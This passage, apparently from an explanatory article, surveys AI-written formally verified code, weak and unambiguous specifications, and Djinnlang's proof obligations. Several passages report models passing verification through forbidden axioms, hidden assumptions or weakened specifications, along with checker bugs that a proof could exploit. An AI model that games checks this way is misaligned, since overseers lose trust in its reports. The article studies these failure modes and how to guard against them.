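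*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a proof. One VeriContest problem is to reverse the digits of a signed 32-bit number and return 0 if the result doesn't fit. The benchmark supplies the Rust code and the specification. Conventional tools translate the code into Lean, and the specification becomes a theorem that the function returns the specified answer for every 32-bit input.

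The code tracks the digits it still has to read and the digits it has already reversed. For the input 123, this pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the invariant that neither number is negative and that continuing from the current pair leads to the right answer. It proved by induction that this holds throughout the loop, then extended the proof to the code around the loop. The proof took about two minutes and passed on the third official check.

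Serbanuta's team obtained proofs for all 1,007 problems this way. The table compares this with other recent results. The DafnyBench figure comes from *AxDafny* (2026), and the one in the last row from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | What the model receives | Result | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DafnyBench | Dafny programs without their proof hints | 725 of 782 | Dafny accepts the program and the specification is unchanged |
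| VeriContest, proofs only | Rust code and a specification | 1,007 of 1,007 | Lean accepts a proof of every theorem |
| VERINA and AlgoVeri | Fixed formal statements in Lean | 189 of 189 and 77 of 77 | Lean accepts a proof of the statement or of its opposite |
| CLEVER | Fixed formal statements in Lean | 113 of 143 | The same |
| AEGIS | Statements about Rust programs translated into Lean | 1,054 of 2,000 | Lean accepts a proof within 30 minutes |
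| VeriContest, LeetCode problems from start to finish | A description in English | 535 of 6,870 attempts | The code, specification and proof all pass |

Comparing these results depends on how each defines success. Ganguly and colleagues count a task as resolved even if the system proves the statement false. Such a proof can be useful because it reveals a mistake in the program or the specification, but it doesn't produce a verified program. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software projects, counts a project only if the agent proves every specification, because the code may violate any that is left unproved.

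Verus results have improved too. Claude Opus 5.5 found Verus proofs for 49 of the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest reference proofs, though it may have seen those proofs in training. The benchmarks can still be made harder. *SeVerus* (Ferreira, 2026) took real Verus projects and gradually removed the helper theorems that a proof could build on. Agents, including those using GPT-6 models, then succeeded less often and cost more to run.

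The last row of the table uses an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but it points to a problem with specifications that better provers won't solve. VeriContest reports that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92 percent of problems but an acceptable specification for only 48 percent. Now that models can write most of the proofs, specifications are probably the main obstacle.

### Verifying a robot's controller

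Few companies write safety-critical software in Dafny or Lean. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore let the language model write Java within strict rules. Their system, FORGE, uses conventional tools to convert the Java into formal models of the controller's operating modes and the transitions between them. Three verifiers then check these models. Dafny checks the conditions on each transition, FDR4 checks whether the controller can get stuck or run forever without responding, and Isabelle proves general statements about the modes. When a check fails, FORGE turns the error into instructions for the next attempt.

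In one case, the code for a robot that searches for gas leaks didn't handle events that occurred after the robot entered its final mode. Dafny and FDR4 accepted the code, but Isabelle couldn't complete its proof, and the instructions for the next version added an idle step.

FORGE ran Claude Opus 4.8 five times on each of three controllers. All 15 runs passed every verifier within two or three attempts. In another 15 runs, the model received compilation and conversion errors but not verifier errors, and every final program failed at least one verifier. None of the 30 single attempts without feedback passed.

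The runs without verifier feedback stopped as soon as the visible checks passed, so some of them had fewer attempts. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because ten of the runs without verifier feedback got a second attempt and still failed, while 12 of the 15 runs with full feedback passed on their second attempt.

The verifiers check the formal models, not the Java program itself. FORGE's conversion is deterministic, but Wei and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it faithful. If it always left out the same transition, the verifiers could approve a model that behaves differently from the robot. Wei and colleagues therefore want an engineer to review the evidence.

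### What still has to be right

A proof removes the need to trust the generator, but everything in the trusted base still has to be correct.

| Component | What can go wrong | Countermeasures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Wrong programs satisfy it, or it omits something important | Human review; trying it on right and wrong answers |
| Proof | It assumes the difficult steps | Fixing the statement in advance; listing all assumptions |
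| Checker | A bug lets it accept a false statement | Several independent checkers; checkers that come with their own proof |
| Translator and compiler | The program that runs differs from the one in the proof | Comparing outputs; translation validation; a verified compiler |
| Libraries and runtime | Unverified code underneath the program fails | Fuzzing; updates |
| Hardware | A fault changes the result of the check or of the program | Repeating the check on other machines |

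**Specifications.** A verifier may accept a program because its specification left little to prove. Vempaty and colleagues recreated an existing system in which a model writes Dafny code that conventional tools convert to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the system's HumanEval programs, but 94.7 percent of those had no `ensures` clause, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but not whether the programs give the right answers. The example in the system's prompt also lacked an `ensures` clause, so the omissions may have little to do with the model's abilities.

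Weak conditions are harder to spot than missing ones. If a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least 0, a program that always returns 0 passes. Vempaty's system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, yet 11 percent of its fully verified Rust programs in one collection and 15 percent in another failed hidden tests. Some of those failures could have other causes, such as errors in the translation or the tests. Reviewers can look for weak conditions by turning each condition into a small program and running it on answers known to be right or wrong. For the list 5, 3, 7, the condition should accept 7 and reject 0, so this check would catch the weak condition, which accepts both.

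Specifications also tend to leave out speed. In one set of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems, *AxDafny* produced verified programs for 52, but only six passed the original tests. Of the others, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfy a specification with algorithms whose running time grows exponentially.

Verification languages let programmers assume a step and prove it later. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes Verus code that counted as verified even though such assumptions hid weakened specifications. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 sampled tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 without forbidden axioms. To prevent this, Serbanuta and colleagues didn't let the model change the code or the theorem, and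 had Lean list all the axioms each proof used.

In July 2026, two bugs were found within a week in Lean's kernel, which checks proofs. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). The second involved an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published. The fix came one hour after the bug report, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

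The second bug also exposed a limit of using several checkers. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and according to Lean, Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both. An attacker who knows a bug in each checker can make both fail on the same proof, even if that would rarely happen by chance.

Lean's community responded with more and better checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers in a public comparison and describes writing one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

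Faults outside the kernel can matter too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean apparently accepting a nonsensical proof because of a bug in a function that cuts up text.

**Libraries and runtime.** A post on kirancodes.me describes two bugs found by fuzzing a file-compression library that had been verified in Lean. One was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every running Lean program, where a specially made 156-byte file could cause a memory error. The other was in the library's archive reader, which relied on a size stated in the file without checking it.

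### What proofs cost and where they don't reach

Proofs for small programs have become cheap and fast. Serbanuta and colleagues needed 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems because some required several. The typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the total cost was $1,792. FORGE's runs took between about two and 15 minutes, excluding the model's writing time.

Harder statements can take much more computation to prove. Some proofs by Ganguly and colleagues involved more than 300 copies of the model. On AEGIS, their system proved 84 percent of statements about special cases but only 31 percent of those that give a program's full contract, which are closer to what a user would want.

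The tools also don't cover every kind of program. Serbanuta and colleagues had to rewrite the code or part of the specification for 27 problems, sometimes because their tools couldn't handle ordinary text characters or decimal numbers. AEGIS leaves out programs that keep information between calls, and FORGE handles only controllers that react to events. Much business software depends on databases, networks and several processes running at once. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results carry over to the code they verify for customers, which has no specifications written in advance.

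If a model regenerates the program in every build, it also has to find new proofs each time. At Serbanuta's prices, weekly builds of a project with 1,325 theorems would cost about $93,000 a year, and a build could fail even if nobody had changed anything. A team that stores the program with its proof can recheck both without calling the model again.

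## Can a specification leave the model nothing to decide?

If a model writes a new program and a new proof for every build, the proofs rule out programs that break the specification. But two builds can behave differently wherever the specification leaves a choice open. For example, both versions of the customer program meet the two sorting conditions (same records, surnames in order), so a verifier would accept either, and Ruth Okafor could still get a second letter.

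### Verified programs that disagree

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification *weak* if two programs that satisfy it can give different outputs for the same valid input, and *strong* if it allows exactly one output for each valid input. To find weak specifications, their tool applies mutation testing to verified Dafny methods. If Dafny still accepts a mutant, the tool runs the mutant and the original on many inputs and compares their outputs.

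One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification requires only that the answer be at least zero. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original method returns 462. A version that always returns 0 also passes verification.

Of 3,910 verified methods from two collections, 3,323 had weak specifications. That share exaggerates the problem, because the larger collection includes a deliberately weak specification for each task. But even among specifications labelled strong, 252 of 359 were weak in the larger collection's single-method files, where the labels came from a language model's instructions. In the smaller collection, where people assigned the labels, 19 of the 185 labelled strong were weak.

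Experts also leave gaps in the specifications of real systems. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. It carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Other researchers switched off the code that removes repeated requests, and the system still passed verification.

### One output for each input

Henniger and colleagues designed their language Djinnlang to reject weak specifications. Let x stand for a program's inputs and o for its output. Let pre(x) be the condition that valid inputs must meet, and let q(x, o) mean that the specification accepts output o for input x. The *unambiguity obligation* is

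∀x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⟹ o₁ = o₂.

In other words, if the specification accepts two outputs for the same valid input, they must be the same output. The *existence obligation* is

∀x: pre(x) ⟹ ∃o: q(x, o),

which means that every valid input has at least one acceptable output. If both hold, each valid input has exactly one.

Henniger and colleagues give the example of finding the largest number in a list. The specification requires the list to contain at least one number. The result r must be in the list, and every number x in the list must satisfy x ≤ r. The specification does not include a method for finding r.

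To prove unambiguity, suppose that o₁ and o₂ both qualify. Since o₂ is in the list, o₂ ≤ o₁, and since o₁ is in the list, o₁ ≤ o₂, so they are equal. Existence holds because any list with at least one number has a largest one. Removing any of the three conditions breaks one of the proofs:

| Condition removed | Example list | Outputs the specification accepts | Obligation that fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
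| None | 3, 7, 5 | 7 | None |
| The result is in the list | 3, 7, 5 | 7, 8, 9 and so on | Unambiguity |
| No number is larger than the result | 3, 7, 5 | 3, 5 or 7 | Unambiguity |
| The list isn't empty | Empty | None | Existence |

As the first section described, a conventional translator turns the specification into empty Dafny functions and statements to prove, and a model fills them in. The model runs as a coding agent and revises its work until the verifier accepts it. Before each check, the translator regenerates the Dafny specification from the original file, in case the agent changed its copy. It also checks that the agent kept every statement to prove word for word and didn't use shortcuts such as Dafny's `assume`.

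Djinnlang encourages programmers to state the same fact twice, which they usually avoid, because contradictions reveal mistakes. For example, a specification for writing a number as text might calculate each digit as a remainder after division by 10, and separately require every character to be a digit from 0 to 9. If somebody types 100 instead of 10, no output satisfies both requirements for a number such as 12, so the existence proof fails.

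Other tools check whether a specification is unambiguous but don't make this a condition for compiling. Silva and colleagues' tool and *SpecAgent* (2026) call a function twice with the same arguments and use a verifier to try to prove that the results are equal. The verifier uses only the function's specification, not its code, so the proof can succeed only if the specification fixes the result. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a quicker but less conclusive test that makes small changes to a correct output and checks whether the specification still accepts it.

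### Ties between customers

Sorting whole numbers is unambiguous, because swapping two equal numbers leaves the list unchanged. The proof uses the fact that two numbers are equal if each is less than or equal to the other.

Customer records sorted by surname can tie even when they are different records. If a file contains two customers named Okafor, either can come first, so the two sorting conditions accept two outputs. The unambiguity obligation is therefore false, and nobody can prove it. Djinnlang would not produce a program until the developer specified how to order the tied records.

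Keeping customers with the same surname in file order settles every tie. Breaking ties by first name wouldn't be enough, because the file might contain two customers called Ruth Okafor. With the file-order rule, the model could choose any sorting method, and Ruth would still come before Amara in every build. Ruth could still get a second letter if somebody changed the rule overnight, but a reviewer could see that edit in the specification.

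Specifying everything can make an implementation harder to improve. According to the LLVM project, tests that depend on how `std::sort` happens to order ties make it harder to switch to faster sorting algorithms. A specification that requires file order similarly limits the choice of algorithm.

Developers also have to settle details that nobody cares about, such as the exact wording of error messages. Henniger and colleagues hope to allow exceptions for these. Djinnlang already lets a function use ambiguous rules, as long as the function determines which result is correct. The researchers' specification of a Sudoku solver starts with the rules of Sudoku, under which some puzzles have several solutions. It then requires the solution that comes first when the grids are compared cell by cell.

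### Three specifications, two models

The three test programs were the Sudoku solver, a compression program and an interpreter for a small programming language. Their specifications had 70, 81 and 166 lines and led to 256 obligations in total. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, each proved all 256. Each model then had one round to make its programs faster without breaking the proofs.

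The largest test was Djinnlang's own translator, whose 4,088-line specification produces 2,106 obligations. The researchers first had a model write a temporary translator in Python and checked its output by hand. GPT-6 Astra then wrote 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof over several days, at an estimated cost of $1,950. The finished translator could regenerate its own obligations byte for byte and rerun its own proof.

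While the researchers were drafting that specification, four obligations turned out to be impossible to prove because the draft was wrong. This is probably the best evidence that the obligations help people as well as constrain models.

For the three smaller programs, Claude's first versions cost about $360 and the faster versions another $666. The work took 21 hours. The 81-line compression specification alone took 6.3 hours and $236 before optimization. GPT-6 Astra did everything in 33 minutes for about $47. The costs are estimates at list prices, and the two tools record usage differently, so the comparison is rough.

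The results are encouraging, but three programs and a translator are a small sample. Henniger and colleagues chose the three programs partly because they were easy to specify neatly. Language models wrote the specifications, which the researchers then checked carefully, so the experiment doesn't show how well ordinary programmers would write them.

A model might also fail to find a proof. The programmer may then not know whether the specification contradicts itself, the proof is difficult, or the model is too weak. This didn't happen with any of the four programs, but it seems more likely with larger ones.

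### Same answers, different programs

The specifications fixed the outputs, but the two models' programs ran at very different speeds. The table gives running times in seconds.

| Task | Claude Fable 5.1, first version | Claude Fable 5.1, optimized | GPT-6 Astra, first version | GPT-6 Astra, optimized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.65 | 0.13 | Over 900 | 47.84 |
| Compressing 4 MB of text | 0.91 | 0.63 | Crashed | 25.63 |
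| A billion interpreter steps | 76.9 | 18.5 | 211.7 | 189.3 |

On the hardest Sudoku workload, one optimized program was nearly 370 times as fast as the other, although both had passed the same obligations. GPT-6 Astra, which produced the slower program, spent much less time on the task and might have caught up if it had spent more. But if a team regenerated the solver every week, it could take 0.13 seconds one week and 48 seconds the next to produce the same answers.

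The proofs show that each program eventually finishes, but not how long it will take. GPT-6 Astra's first Sudoku solver was still running when the researchers stopped it after 15 minutes. An attacker might look for valid inputs that make a verified program extremely slow. Henniger and colleagues plan to let programmers specify limits on how running time grows with the size of the input.

GPT-6 Astra's first compression program crashed after about a tenth of a second because it ran out of stack space, the memory that keeps track of unfinished function calls. The obligations did not limit how much stack space the program could use.

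A program can reveal secrets through side channels such as timing, even if every output is correct. For example, a password check that stops at the first wrong character takes slightly longer when more of the guess is right. Djinnlang hides details such as timing by design, so programmers can't require two guesses to take the same time.

In Djinnlang, programmers can specify that a program prints one word and then another, and the proof guarantees that order. But they can't yet state a general rule, such as requiring the program to close every file it opens. Djinnlang also doesn't support threads that share data, and the proof doesn't cover the code that connects a program to the operating system.

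A team can keep a good program and improve its speed separately. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses agents to search for a faster version of an existing program, along with a proof that the two are equivalent. The team can then store the faster version instead of hoping that the next build is as fast.

### Specifications in plain English

In *specification-driven development*, developers write a specification and an agent writes code from it. Most tools for this use specifications written in ordinary language. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* introduces one of them, Spec Kit, and describes specifications as "living, executable artifacts" that serve as the project's shared source of truth. Spec Kit guides developers from a specification to a plan and a list of tasks for a coding agent.

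The people who want the software can read a specification written in English, but nobody can prove that it allows only one behaviour. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) credits Spec Kit with making requirements easier to trace but calls its specifications "informal and uncheckable".

*Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) found that a longer specification didn't always lead to better programs. The coding tool Kiro wrote a specification of about 1,597 lines, while Gemini's had about 193. When Gemini rewrote a Kiro specification in its own preferred form, the results changed substantially, but the same step didn't consistently help GitHub Copilot. The outcome therefore depends on how a specification is written and which agent reads it, as well as on what it requires.

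English specifications can also fall out of date. According to *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), Kiro's workflow deletes them once a feature ships. Researchers are only starting to measure how common this is. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) presents 5,979 proposed changes to specifications from 581 projects, but leaves for future work the question of how often teams keep specifications and code consistent.

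*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) describes an English counterpart to Djinnlang's self-translation. Claude Code wrote a small coding agent from an English specification, and the new agent then wrote another version of itself from the same text. Both versions passed a manual check against the specification, but nobody has proved that they behave alike.

### Is it what people wanted?

A specification can be unambiguous and still be wrong. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that should remove the first element of an array, but whose formal specification requires the result to be the array without its last element. The specification allows exactly one output for each array, and that output is usually wrong.

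Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. A request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or dropping every number that appears more than once (1, 3, 4). A developer could write an unambiguous specification for either meaning, and verification wouldn't show which one the user meant.

Examples can reveal some mistakes in a specification before anybody writes the program. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements found in both lists, and experts had rated it strong. But an automatic check with altered outputs showed that it also accepted an empty result, because it did not require the result to include every shared element.

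Another approach is to translate the formal specification back into English. In claimcheck, one model describes the specification without seeing the original request, so it can't just copy it. A second model compares the description with the request. Amster and colleagues tested this on short Dafny specifications and scored each method by averaging the share of correct specifications it accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected. Their method scored 93.1 percent, compared with 84.0 percent for a single model that saw both texts.

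Part of that gain came from better instructions, since the single model reached 88.9 percent when its prompt also included a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a version of the two-step method did no better than the single model with the list. Stronger models may benefit less from the extra step, at least for specifications this short.

Asking a model for several specifications and choosing the most common one can fail for the same reason as voting among programs. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked a model 30 times to specify a short programming task. Eight answers shared the same mistake and only five were correct, so the vote selected a wrong specification.

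One approach has the model write the specification in two artificial languages, designed so that the model can't reuse the structure of one answer in the other. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative tested, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0 percent on HumanEval+ and 42.9 percent on LiveCodeBench. If the two versions aren't equivalent, the request itself may be ambiguous, and somebody needs to ask the user what they meant.

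TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, does this with small examples. It generates several programs from a request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and generating enough different programs for a large project would be expensive.

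A failed unambiguity proof could supply such questions more directly. If the model can show why the proof fails, it has an input and two different outputs that both satisfy the specification. For the customer program, the input could be a file containing Ruth and Amara Okafor. The company could then choose between the two output lists, even if nobody there can read Dafny.
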